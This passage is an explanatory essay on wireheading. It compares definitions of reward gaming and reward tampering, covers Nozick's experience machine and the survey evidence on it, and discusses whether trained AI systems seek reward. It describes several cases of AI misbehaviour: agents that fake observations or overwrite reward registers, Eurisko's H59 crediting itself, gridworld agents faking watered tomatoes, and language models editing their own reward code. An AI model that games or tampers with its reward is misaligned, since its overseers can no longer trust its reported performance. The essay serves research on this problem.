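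His definition starts with a goal G, which may be only implicit. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards G, it manipulates a narrow measurement channel that is meant to measure G, so that the channel no longer does. "Narrow" means the channel is much smaller than what it measures. A barometer qualifies because it is tiny compared with the atmosphere, but the carbon dioxide does not, because it changes the whole atmosphere.

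Armstrong thought Heinisch's definition was too general, because it could count the carbon dioxide case as wireheading if the agent's model didn't distinguish between gases. It would also cover nearly every case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. A school that drills its pupils for a test is aiming at a measure, but it is still teaching them, so Armstrong doesn't call this wireheading, though changing the marks afterwards would count.

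Narrowness is a matter of degree. If the domes grew until they merged into one around the planet, the plan would gradually stop being wireheading. A reader replied that no reasonably simple utility function would favour domes of medium size. That may make borderline cases rare, but it leaves the border undefined.

In a real case, an AI trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners went round in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the course. Armstrong leans against calling this wireheading, because hitting targets is much of what the game is about. He would be more inclined to use the term if an AI found a similar trick in SimCity, where the score is supposed to reflect how well the player runs an entire city.

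The goal G also makes whether an AI is wireheading depend on someone's wishes. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, describes an AI that gets its reward when a human tester presses a button, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. If the AI's makers wanted an honest test, this is wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector whom the makers want to send away satisfied, the same software behaving in the same way has done what they wanted.

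### Which part of the agent changed

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, based their definition on a causal graph of the agent's parts. They call an agent *dualistic* if its actions directly affect only the state of the world, and *partially embedded* if they can also affect its own observations, rewards or beliefs. An agent that acts on anything besides the state is wireheading. There are six ways to do this:

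| Part the agent changes | Example in the factory |
|---|---|
| Reward signal | Write 9,999 in the register |
| Reward function | Make the scoring program return 9,999 for anything |
| Observation | Put a picture in front of the camera |
| Observation function | Alter the camera so that every scene looks like a full tray |
| Belief | Edit the stored estimate of how many clips there are |
| Belief update | Make the agent treat all evidence as evidence of a full tray |

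As with the delusion box, the way an agent's reward is calculated determines which route it has a reason to use. Basing the reward on beliefs, as Hibbard proposed, can remove the incentive to fake observations, but it may give the agent a reason to edit its beliefs.

Majha and colleagues also define which agents are vulnerable. Let Π_D(q) be the set of policies for a dualistic agent in environment q, and Π_P(q) the set for a partially embedded one. The embedded agent is *wirehead-vulnerable* if

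Π_D(q) ≠ Π_P(q)

in every environment where neither set contains all possible policies. It is *strongly* wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have no policy in common. The idea is that such an agent behaves differently because it can reach its own parts. For this to work, the sets must contain the policies that the agents would choose, since merely being able to tamper would otherwise make an agent vulnerable.

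Simulations tested the first four routes on small grids, where a special tile corrupted one part of the agent. In one version, stepping on the tile set every later reward to about 10¹⁶. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used the tile, while weaker ones sometimes failed to.

This definition doesn't depend on what anybody wants, which is also its main weakness. If the factory agent adjusted a blurred camera to get a more accurate count, that would be wireheading, because the agent would be changing its observation function. Majha and colleagues admit that their definition may include desirable corrections of this kind. Applying it also requires deciding where the state ends and the observation begins, which they call a difficult modelling choice. They loosely treat whatever directly affects the sensors as part of the observation. On that reading, Screen is wireheading, but someone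 who drew the line at the lens could call the picture part of the state.

### Gaming and tampering

Everitt replied to *Defining AI wireheading* that he had stopped using the word "wireheading". He uses *reward hacking* as the general term for cases where the reward an agent observes differs from how well it has really done. He divides this into *reward gaming*, which exploits a mistake in the process that computes the reward, and *reward tampering*, which changes that process. He classifies tampering by its target, much as he and his colleagues did in earlier work.

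The boat in CoastRunners was gaming, since it collected points that the scoring rules awarded. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run any code by making the right sequence of moves. An agent that used this bug to set its own score would be tampering. Both agents only press the game's buttons, but the Mario agent would change how the score is determined.

Everitt and colleagues give a more exact test for tampering with a reward function. The user assumes, perhaps implicitly, that certain conditions will hold, such as that the agent won't edit the program that calculates its reward. The user hopes that under these conditions the program will match, or eventually match, the intended reward function. The agent tampers if it influences the program by making one of the conditions fail. An agent that fixed a blurred camera would pass a test of this kind, because no user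 relies on the camera staying blurred. But no one can apply the test without knowing what the user assumed.

Usage still varies. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for exploiting a badly specified objective and "wireheading" or "reward tampering" for manipulating the reward channel directly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes much the same distinction but then calls wireheading a subset of reward hacking. The paper has just described reward hacking as exploiting a measure that still works as designed, so wireheading can be a subset only in Everitt's broader sense of "reward hacking".

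The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Designers can respond to gaming by specifying the reward better, but a better specification won't help if the agent can overwrite the result. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the problem slightly differently, into flawed rewards and learning environments with bugs or missing constraints. It also gives each its own remedy, but says the boundary between them is fuzzy.

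### Eurisko, Stan and a can of diet soda

One of the oldest machine examples comes from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built to discover new concepts and *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. It gave each heuristic a number called its Worth. *EURISKO* (1983) reports that one of the first heuristics the program created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, nearly the highest possible. The researchers were excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. They eventually found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth.

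This was hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards. Lenat finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it. Yampolskiy quotes another of Lenat's stories, in which Eurisko changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries. It then met its new goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night. This case is closer to Rewrite than H59 is, because the program changed its standard of success instead of falsifying the record that the standard was applied to.

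H59 didn't plan any of this. It had no model of the world and no preference for a high Worth. Heinisch defines an agent as an algorithm that models the effects of its possible actions and takes the one with the highest value, so by that definition H59 was hardly an agent.

A commenter on Heinisch's definition invented a human case, "Stan the Family Man". Stan loves his family and is happy when he knows they are safe, but he has come to believe that his happiness is the real goal and their safety only a means to it. A mad scientist kidnaps him and offers either to kill his family and brainwash him into believing they are alive, or to give them a billion dollars and brainwash him into believing they are dead. Stan will forget having chosen. He has his family killed and is happy. The commenter called this wireheading because Stan has pursued a mistaken idea of what he values.

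The same commenter said that someone who really wants only pleasure is not wireheading when they get an electrode. Another participant thought that any reasonable definition had to include a person with a wire in their brain. They suggested that even drinking diet soda is wireheading, presumably because it tastes sweet without supplying sugar. Heinisch answered that such a person is a wirehead if they consider their true utility function to be genetic fitness.

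The table applies each definition to these cases. Heinisch's definition has two columns because it doesn't specify what "true" utility is. For the definitions by Armstrong and Everitt, the goal is the maker's for machines and the person's own for people. The soda drinker's goal is just a sweet drink.

| Case | Heinisch, by the agent's own utility | Heinisch, by the maker's goal or genetic fitness | Armstrong | Majha and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues |
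|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, by an agent that ranks the camera's count | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the picture is part of the observation | Tampering |
| Overwrite, by an agent that ranks the register | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tampering |
| Eurisko's H59 | Hardly applies | Yes, if a rule can be an agent | Yes, if a rule can be an agent | Yes, if the list of discoverers is part of the reward process | Tampering |
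| Electrode, for a person who wants only pleasure | No | Yes | No | Yes | Neither |
| Diet soda | No | Yes | No | Unclear | Neither |
| Paperclip maximiser whose maker wanted something else | No | Yes | No | No | Gaming |
| Stan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tampering |

The paperclip maximiser shows why Armstrong wanted a narrower definition than Heinisch's. It may use up everything to make clips, which would leave its maker worse off than the maker of the agent that overwrites its register. But the clips are real and no measurement has gone wrong, so calling this wireheading would erase the distinction between having the wrong goal and corrupting a measure.

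### Whose standard counts

The maker's standard is the natural one for deciding whether a machine has done its job. It doesn't help predict what the machine will do, because the verdict can change while the machine stays the same, as in the inspector example. It also doesn't apply to agents that nobody made.

For people, some writers treat evolution as the maker. Evolution has no intentions, so the standard has to be genetic fitness, which is roughly how many descendants an organism leaves. By this standard, almost everything people enjoy for its own sake is suspect, as the participant who brought up diet soda noticed. He had read that a man could pay a surrogate mother in India $10,000 to bear his child, and joked that he must be a wirehead because he wasn't spending all his money that way.

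Fitness is more useful as an explanation of why organisms don't fake their rewards more often. Tomasik (2014) argues that evolution selects against agents that fake their input signals, though he calls his argument speculative. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) cites work that treats artificial agents similarly, with a search selecting the reward functions that best serve the designer's measure of fitness. In both cases, a process outside the agent shapes what it finds rewarding. That process may explain why an organism likes sweet things, but it doesn't give the organism a reason to want descendants.

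The remaining standard is the agent's own, which is much harder to violate. An agent that scores plans by its current utility function can wirehead by this standard only if it is mistaken about the world, relies on a poor substitute for what it values, or has parts that work against each other. The agent that thinks pictures produce clips is mistaken about the world, and Stan relies on a poor substitute.

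Addiction may be an example of the third. One reader of Armstrong's post argued that heroin addicts rationally choose to feel good, and that their choice looks like wireheading only to people who judge their values from outside. Armstrong mostly agreed but pointed out that addicts sometimes prefer not to have heroin. He described himself as mildly addicted to the news, and said he had done things while knowing before, during and afterwards that he didn't want to do them. We can find fault with such behavior without appealing to the purposes of a maker or of evolution.

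Such a conflict can be hard to establish, however. We know only from the story that Stan values his family more than his happiness. His choice alone suggests the opposite, and someone who treats utility as a description of choices would say that he got what he preferred. To show that a real person had made Stan's mistake, we would need other evidence, such as what they chose when they weren't confused about their reasons.

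Everitt's test for tampering requires a user whose assumptions the agent can violate. Armstrong's definition requires a goal that the channel is supposed to measure, though this can be the agent's own goal, as it is for Stan. The definition by Majha and colleagues requires no goal, but someone must draw the boundary between the agent's parts and the world. Only Heinisch's definition can be stated entirely in terms of the agent, if "true utility" means what the agent itself values. On that reading, an agent that ranks outcomes by the number in its register is not wireheading when it overwrites that number.

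## The experience machine and what people want

There are two kinds of satisfaction. A want is *fulfilled* when what the person wanted is true. A person *feels satisfied* when they are pleased because they believe they have what they wanted. Stan wanted his family to be safe. After the brainwashing he felt satisfied, but his want was unfulfilled because his family had been killed.

A want can also be fulfilled without giving the person who has it any feeling. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease that everyone believes is fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. His want is fulfilled, because he wanted the recovery itself rather than good news about it. But Parfit found it implausible that this makes his own life go better, so fulfilling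 a want may not always benefit the person who has it.

If a person wants only the feeling of satisfaction, an easy way of producing it is as good as a difficult one. But if they want something to be true, producing the feeling alone doesn't satisfy that want.

### Butler on what desires aim at

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, argued in a book of sermons published in 1726 against the old view that people want food, friends and success only for the pleasure these bring. Hunger is a desire for food. Eating pleases hungry people because they already have this desire, and the same meal would give them little pleasure without it. The pleasure therefore depends on a desire for something other than pleasure. Someone who wanted only their own pleasure would miss most of it, because they wouldn't be glad to get anything else.

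Some pleasures don't depend on a prior desire. The smell of flowers, for example, can please someone who had no wish to smell them. This does little harm to Butler's argument, which needs only some desires to aim at things other than pleasure. A more serious objection is that people may want food as a means to pleasure. Butler shows that the pleasure of eating requires an appetite, but not that people would still want the food if they could have the pleasure without it. To find out, we would have to offer them the pleasure on its own.

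### Nozick's machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagined an offer of simulated experiences. Neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose your experiences from a large library, two years at a time, with a short break between choices. Inside, you believe that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out. In a second version, from 1989, you choose for the rest of your life, with no breaks.

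Nozick's target was hedonism about well-being. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, defines this as the claim that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for the person whose life it is, and pain the only thing bad. The argument against it runs as follows:

1. If hedonism is true, a life in the machine is better for a person than an ordinary life, because it contains more pleasure.
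2. Most people who understand the offer would refuse it.
3. They would refuse because they want some things, such as contact with reality, for their own sake.
4. The best explanation of so many people wanting these things for their own sake is that they really are good in themselves.
5. So pleasure is not the only thing good in itself, and hedonism is false.

The argument needs the fourth premise because what people want doesn't by itself settle what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that people who don't value it are making a mistake. Nozick thought that contact with reality matters whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it matters. A hedonist can therefore accept the second and third premises and reject the fourth. But the second and third premises are enough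 to answer Butler's question, which was about what people want.

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in its tank is neither brave nor cowardly. And we want contact with a reality that people did not construct.

He then imagined further machines to meet these objections. A "transformation machine" would turn you into the sort of person you wanted to be, and a "result machine" would bring about in the world whatever you would have brought about yourself. If you want a famine to end, the result machine can fulfil that want. If you want to write a great novel, it can't, even if it produces the manuscript, because part of what you want is to write it yourself. Such a want corresponds to a utility function that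 ranks the process as well as the outcome.

In 1989 Nozick added an example about parents. Few parents would want their child to have a happy life based on deceptions the child never discovered, with friends who only pretended to admire the child's work and a partner who was secretly unfaithful. Such a person takes pleasure in being loved and admired, but wants the love and admiration to be real.

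### What people chose when asked

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested the second premise on first-year philosophy and marketing students. Each student read one of seven scenarios, including Nozick's own and one about a stranger named Boris. Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He must choose one or the other permanently, and the students who read this scenario had to say which was best for him.

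Felipe De Brigard (2010) had already reversed the question by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were in the machine now. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the scenario, a man comes to your door, explains that your life so far has been a computer program, and asks if you want to be unplugged. De Brigard told one group nothing about their real lives. He told a second group that in real life they were in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were rich artists in Monaco.

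Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared a short version of Nozick's machine with a pill that makes people feel much better but doesn't change what they perceive. In an online survey reported in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) rewrote the Boris case so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018) also used an online survey, presented at a conference as *Experience Machine Experiments*. He asked one group about a tidied version of Nozick's machine and told another that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own.

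| Study | Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 students | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Weijers, 77 students | Machine for Boris, who is happier there | 55% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay in; real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay in; real life is in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 24 students | Stay in; real life is in Monaco | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine | 29% |
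| Hindriks and Douven | Take the pill | 53% |
| Weijers, 140 people online | Enter the tidied machine | 42% |
| Weijers, 101 people online | Enter it when family and friends have entered their own | 68% |
| Rowland, 81 people online | Machine for Boris, who is equally happy either way | 10% |

A majority refused each version of the original offer, so the second premise holds. But the majorities ranged from 58 to 84 per cent, far from the near-unanimity that many philosophers assumed.

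### How much status quo bias explains

De Brigard explained the refusals by *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. In Nozick's version, people keep things as they are by refusing the machine. Many more people choose the machine in De Brigard's version, where they are already in it and would have to leave to change anything.

The prison result is poor evidence for this, since people have an obvious reason to avoid prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only that result, in which 13 per cent chose reality, and this makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was. The group told nothing about real life is a better comparison, and 46 per cent of them chose to stay in the machine. When De Brigard told another group that real life was nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent chose to stay.

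The Monaco result is more telling. A rich artist's life is real and presumably very pleasant, so wanting either reality or pleasure was a reason to leave. Half the students still chose to stay, so something about the life they already had must have mattered to them.

They were not necessarily biased. Basil Smith (2011) argued that someone who leaves the machine loses everyone they know, and that it is rational to hold on to people one values. He surveyed a broader sample from two countries, stressing that participants would have to start life again if they left, and 71 per cent preferred the machine.

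*Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2011) argued that status quo bias was the best explanation for refusing the machine. Weijers tried to isolate this effect in surveys that year by comparing the Boris case with a similar one in which the stranger had always lived in reality. About 60 per cent recommended the machine for Boris, who had lived half his life in each, against 48 per cent for the stranger who had always lived in reality. This 12-point difference was less than a third of the gap between the Boris case and Nozick's. The rest came from choosing for a stranger and from removing distracting details. When Weijers repeated the surveys in 2012 with slightly different wording, the same comparison seems to have shown almost no effect. A gap as large as the one he found in 2012 would turn up by chance nearly half the time.

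So the evidence that the status quo matters by itself is weak, and attachment to particular people may explain much of what looks like bias. In Weijers's online surveys, acceptance rose by 26 points when family and friends had already gone. Weijers (2019) concluded in *There's No Place Like Home* that people matter more to us than reality does, and that Nozick overrated reality.

The result can also be read as support for Nozick. In both surveys, the machine offered improved simulations of the participants' favourite people, so someone who cared only about the experience of their company could have had it, with more pleasure, in either case. If many refused only while the real people were still outside, they apparently wanted the people themselves, which is a desire about the world. But a preference for the status quo could also explain the result, because a person whose whole family has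 left has already lost the life they were used to.

Rowland's simpler criticism of the Boris case is that a person can value reality for its own sake and still think a much more enjoyable life is worth more. When he made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Buscicchi, who also wrote the encyclopedia's article, objects that reality is a "freebie" in this version. Nobody can be certain that hedonism is true, so a person who thinks there is even a one per cent chance that reality matters should choose reality if they can do so without giving up any pleasure. Rowland also gave no option for calling the two lives equal, although he reports that only one of the 73 said they would have used it. Most of the 73 explained their choice by saying that reality matters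 in itself. His survey is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much. The original Boris case suggests that for about half of people a large gain in pleasure outweighs reality.

### What a hedonist can say

Hedonists have other ways to discount the refusals. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey gave reasons that ignored the terms of the offer, such as a fear that it would break down. Others mentioned responsibilities to their families, which concern what is right rather than what is good for oneself. Philosophers are no more reliable: Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found such failures of imagination in 46 per cent of philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of other people who did. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, now adds risk aversion as an explanation.

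Matthew Silverstein (2000) offered a deeper debunking argument, claiming that pleasure shapes all our desires. On his view, we want real friends and real achievements because pursuing them has generally made us happy, so the desire for reality is no evidence against hedonism. Even if this doubtful claim about how desires form is true, it explains where a want came from, which may differ from what the want is for. A child who first practised the piano for sweets may later want to play well, and sweets alone would no longer fulfil that want. Silverstein's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to the fourth premise, which infers value from wanting, than to the third.

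The strongest hedonist position is that people want things besides pleasure, but getting those things is not always good for them. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble bases hedonism on the "experience requirement," the claim that something can benefit or harm you only if it affects what your experience is like. Parfit's example of the stranger supports this, because it is hard to see how the stranger's recovery could have improved Parfit's life if he never heard about it.

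Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman (1994), however, suggests that how well a life goes depends on more than experience. One man has a loving family and the respect of his colleagues. Another has the same experiences, but everyone around him is pretending for personal gain. Most people judge that the first man has the better life, although both lives contain equal pleasure. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply to such cases that the real life does more good for others, and that we mistake this for its being better for the person who lives it. That reply is plausible for a scientist whose discoveries are real, but less so for the businessman, because being deceived seems bad *for him* even if he does as much good for others as the first man does.

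The philosopher David Pearce tries to avoid the choice between pleasure and reality. People tend to return to their usual level of happiness after good and bad events, a pattern called the hedonic treadmill. Pearce proposes raising that level genetically while leaving people's responses to events intact. If someone's days now range from −5 to +5 on a scale of happiness, they might range from +5 to +15 afterwards. A failed project would still feel worse than a successful one, so the person would still learn from it and have a reason to do better. They would keep their friends and most of what they now care about, without having to enter an experience machine.

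Pearce's proposal avoids Nozick's objection about lost contact with reality, but not his concern that emotions should be fitting as well as connected to facts. On the new scale, a friend's death might bring someone down only to +5, which still feels good. Hindriks and Douven's pill also separated feelings from circumstances without hiding the circumstances, and 53 per cent accepted it, which suggests that people disagree about how much fittingness matters. Pearce's proposal is attractive largely because it lets people keep the other things they want, so it doesn't show that pleasure is all that matters.

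### Satisfaction by changing the want

Changing what people want, instead of the world, can also close the gap between what they want and what they have. Unlike the experience machine, this can produce wants that really are fulfilled.

Parfit imagined offering to improve your life with an addictive drug. You would wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire wouldn't be pleasant or painful in itself, but it would become very painful if you didn't fulfil it within an hour. The injection would give no pleasure either. Parfit would supply all you need for life, free of charge, so you would always fulfil the desire at once.

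If a life goes better the more desires a person fulfils, weighted by their strength, the drug is a great benefit, because it adds 365 strong, fulfilled desires a year. Yet almost nobody would accept the drug. The example shows that we can't measure how well a life goes by adding up fulfilled desires, because someone can raise the total by creating desires in order to fulfil them.

Parfit's remedy was to count only *global* preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. You would rather have a life without the addiction, and you may still prefer this after you are addicted. Like Gandhi when he refuses the pill, you can judge the new desire by something other than itself.

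The social theorist Jon Elster examined the loss of wants in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster used the term *adaptive preferences* for preferences that people unconsciously adjust to what they can get. The fox starts with a frustrated want and ends with none, although it still has no grapes. If we judge only by whether its wants are fulfilled, it is as well off as a fox that ate the grapes.

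Adaptive preferences are a harder problem for Parfit's remedy than the drug is, because adaptation can also shape global preferences. A woman who has never had a chance to go to school may prefer her life, taken as a whole, without an education. Counting her satisfied preferences would then make her exclusion look harmless.

Elster concluded that we have to ask how people came to have their wants. He distinguished adaptation from learning, as when the fox tastes the grapes and finds them sour, and from deliberately training oneself to want less. These are often hard for an observer to tell apart, but one useful test is to put the grapes within reach. If the fox immediately wants them again, it probably hadn't learned anything about them. But that doesn't show that adapting was a mistake. Someone who loses their sight and stops wanting to paint may have done the best thing open to them, even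 if the want would return with their sight.

### Wanting without liking

The work of Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, casts doubt on whether even a hedonist could call the rat at Olds and Milner's lever satisfied. He argues that *wanting* something, in the sense of being driven to get it, and *liking* it, in the sense of enjoying it, depend on different processes in the brain.

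Berridge measured liking separately from effort by observing facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do. Berridge and Terry Robinson (1998) studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain systems. The rats no longer wanted food and would have starved beside it if nobody had fed them, but they still liked sugar and licked their lips at it as much as before.

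Electrodes can produce wanting without liking. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein (1991) stimulated rats in the lateral hypothalamus, a region that rats will also press a lever to stimulate. The rats ate much more, but their facial reactions to the taste showed no more enjoyment and, if anything, more distaste. Dopamine seems to matter mainly for wanting, while liking depends more on the brain's own opioids, acting at a few small sites. Facial reactions are only an indirect sign of pleasure, but lever-pressing is even less direct.

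In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath let a patient known as B-19 control the current to an electrode in his own brain. The man pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a session and protested when the experimenters took it away. Heath wrote that the patient reported pleasure. Berridge and colleagues have questioned this, because the published reports don't quote the patient saying that the current felt good. The reports most clearly describe sexual arousal and an urge to press again.

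If the current mostly produces wanting, it resembles Parfit's drug. Each press fulfils a desire that the electrode has created, and the next desire follows at once. The person's desires are fulfilled thousands of times, yet the person may feel little pleasure and never feel satisfied. A hedonist then has as much reason as anyone else to refuse the electrode.

The split also affects what we can infer from choices. A utility function that represents a person's choices ranks pressing the button above everything the person gives up for it. This is consistent with the theory, which makes no claim about enjoyment, but it is a problem for anyone who treats the function as a measure of happiness. Economists often infer what people value from what they do. If someone says they love being with their family but works late every night to buy a better phone, the usual inference is that they value the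 phone more. But they may enjoy the time with their family more and feel less driven to seek it, just as someone can love writing and still put off starting.

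## Reward and goals in trained AI systems

The electrical current in Olds's rats changed what they did afterwards, whether or not they enjoyed it. In machine learning, a training program similarly uses reward to change another program. The agents in the formal models maximise reward or utility by definition, but the designers of a trained system choose only its reward and have to find out after training what, if anything, it pursues.

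### What reward does during training

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In REINFORCE, a standard method of training by reward, the network acts, and the training program compares the reward with a running average and adjusts the parameters:

θ ← θ + α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ are the parameters, r is the reward, b is the running average and α is the step size. π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. Suppose the network chooses between two equally likely actions, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the action taken. With a reward of 1, an average of 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, the parameter rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.04, and the probability of repeating the action rises from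 0.5 to 0.51.

Nothing in this formula requires the network to represent r, or even to receive it as input. The update also works only on what the network has done. AIXI can compare Overwrite with Build before trying either, but a network that has never written to the register gets no direct push towards writing to it. (An indirect push is possible, because the same parameters control its behaviour in many situations.)

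Suppose that a network runs the paperclip factory and has learned in training to put the picture in front of the camera. It may have a *habit*, which means that reward strengthened the movements and the network repeats them without predicting what they lead to. It may have a *score goal*, and choose whatever it predicts will raise its score. Or it may have a *misspecified task goal*, such as wanting clip-shaped things in front of the lens, because its training never distinguished them from clips. Two tests would tell these apart:

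| What the agent has | It finds a larger picture | It learns that the score will now come from scales under the tray |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Keeps using the old picture | Keeps using the old picture |
| Score goal | Switches to the larger picture | Puts something heavy in the tray |
| Misspecified task goal | Switches to the larger picture | Keeps using a picture |

Further training could change any of these responses, so the tests have to come before it.

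### Turner's argument

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not generally aim at reward. He described a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing the rubbish and the bin when the reward arrives, so training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and move it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would strengthen button-pressing and lead it to collect less rubbish. If it already wants rubbish in bins, it will leave the button alone, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people.

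Training keeps whatever gets high reward, but Turner argued that this does not favor wanting reward over wanting other things that lead to the same behavior. If reward arrives exactly when a robot reaches a certain place, training selects just as strongly for wanting to reach that place, or for wanting red objects if the only red object is there. Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, yet few people pursue it.

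Some theorems guarantee a reward-maximising policy, but only after enough exploration. Turner pointed out that a person who learned this way would have to travel across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. Real agents don't try everything, and an agent that did would soon destroy itself.

This is a good argument against assuming that reward must become the goal. It is weaker as a prediction because it relies on cases where doing the task properly also gets the most reward. When training rewards some answers that fail at the task, aiming for a high score gets more reward than aiming to do the task properly, so the updates no longer reinforce the two goals equally.

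Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He had reasoned that an agent would form its other goals long before it knew what reward was. But a language model reads about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may be active from the start of that training, and the updates can strengthen them. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce reward-seeking spontaneously. He would count himself wrong if, across varied settings, a system chose reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

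### Systems that learn to follow reward

Turner's claim covered methods such as REINFORCE, which have no built-in planning. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum discussion of the claim, one participant objected that these methods can still produce a system that pursues reward. In the participant's example, only one of two levers gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left one. If the experimenter then stops the training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left. A network that has a memory and receives a record of its past rewards can learn to switch. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changes to the other, even though its parameters stay fixed.

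The simple network has a habit, while the network with a memory is more flexible because it has learned to tell from its rewards whether a swap has happened. But past rewards are also its evidence about which lever gives reward, so a network whose only goal was to find that lever would behave the same way. The example shows that a method without planning can produce a system that tracks reward, but it does not show whether the system would tamper with a reward.

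Another participant pointed to programs that search. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers, and the program returns the one scored highest by a *reward model*, a program used in place of human judgement. AlphaZero, which plays board games, searches for moves with the best predicted result. Both programs are built to optimise reward. However, best-of-n ranks answers by their current scores, and AlphaZero ranks moves by how the game would go. Neither compares plans by the scores a corrupted scorer would give later. Best-of-n can still pick an answer that fools the reward model, but this is a problem of a misspecified task.

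### Byrnes on desires and what edits them

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steve Byrnes considers agents whose designers build in planning, and he thinks human brains work roughly like this. Such an agent learns a model of the world and learns to predict reward. It can't use the reward function to evaluate imagined cases, so it learns to predict reward only from the rewards it receives.

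Byrnes divides such an agent into a planner with desires and a crude mechanism, which he calls a demon, that edits the desires when they do not match the reward. If the planner gives an event 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the mechanism might make whatever the planner was thinking about at the time less desirable. The whole system tends towards high reward, but the planner pursues the things it desires, which may be food, friendship or a finished job.

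The planner could come to desire reward itself. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is wanting more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, which is caring about nothing else. He expects the weak kind if either appears, because other thoughts will get some of the credit. He gives two reasons why reward might get little of it:

- **Timing.** If credit goes to what came just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal arrives too late to get much.
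- **"Finders keepers".** A child learns that sweets predict a certain reward. Once the prediction is accurate, there is no error left and the editing stops. When the child later learns that a signal in the brain predicts the same reward, nothing makes that signal desirable.

The second reason may be weaker for language models. If a model has the concept of a score before it learns what a particular task requires, "this will score well" could be the first accurate predictor and persist. Byrnes was writing about a different kind of agent, so this is only a possibility.

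In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes explains how someone could deliberately make a planning agent want its reward button pressed. The agent should already understand the world, have few competing drives, see the button on video just before each reward and experience a few presses. This is compatible with Turner's account, in which a robot would leave its button alone because it already wanted something else. Even Byrnes's agent wants the button press that comes before the reward, and not necessarily the reward itself. Byrnes calls the plan terrible, because a capable enough agent would try to take control of the button. One reader doubted that the desire would stay so simple, since human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug.

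### Models that grade themselves

Early experiments used very small simulated worlds. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind tested learning programs on grids where the observed reward could differ from real performance. In one test, the programs had to water tomatoes but could step on a tile that made every tomato look watered. They learned to use the tile. Because they had received reward for stepping on it during training, habit is enough to explain the behavior.

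*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, trained language models on a series of tasks they could game and then gave them access to their own reward code. The models altered the code in well under one per cent of trials. Some of what they learned from the earlier tasks had carried over, so they had acquired more than a narrow habit, but models with a strong goal of getting a high score should have altered the code far more often.

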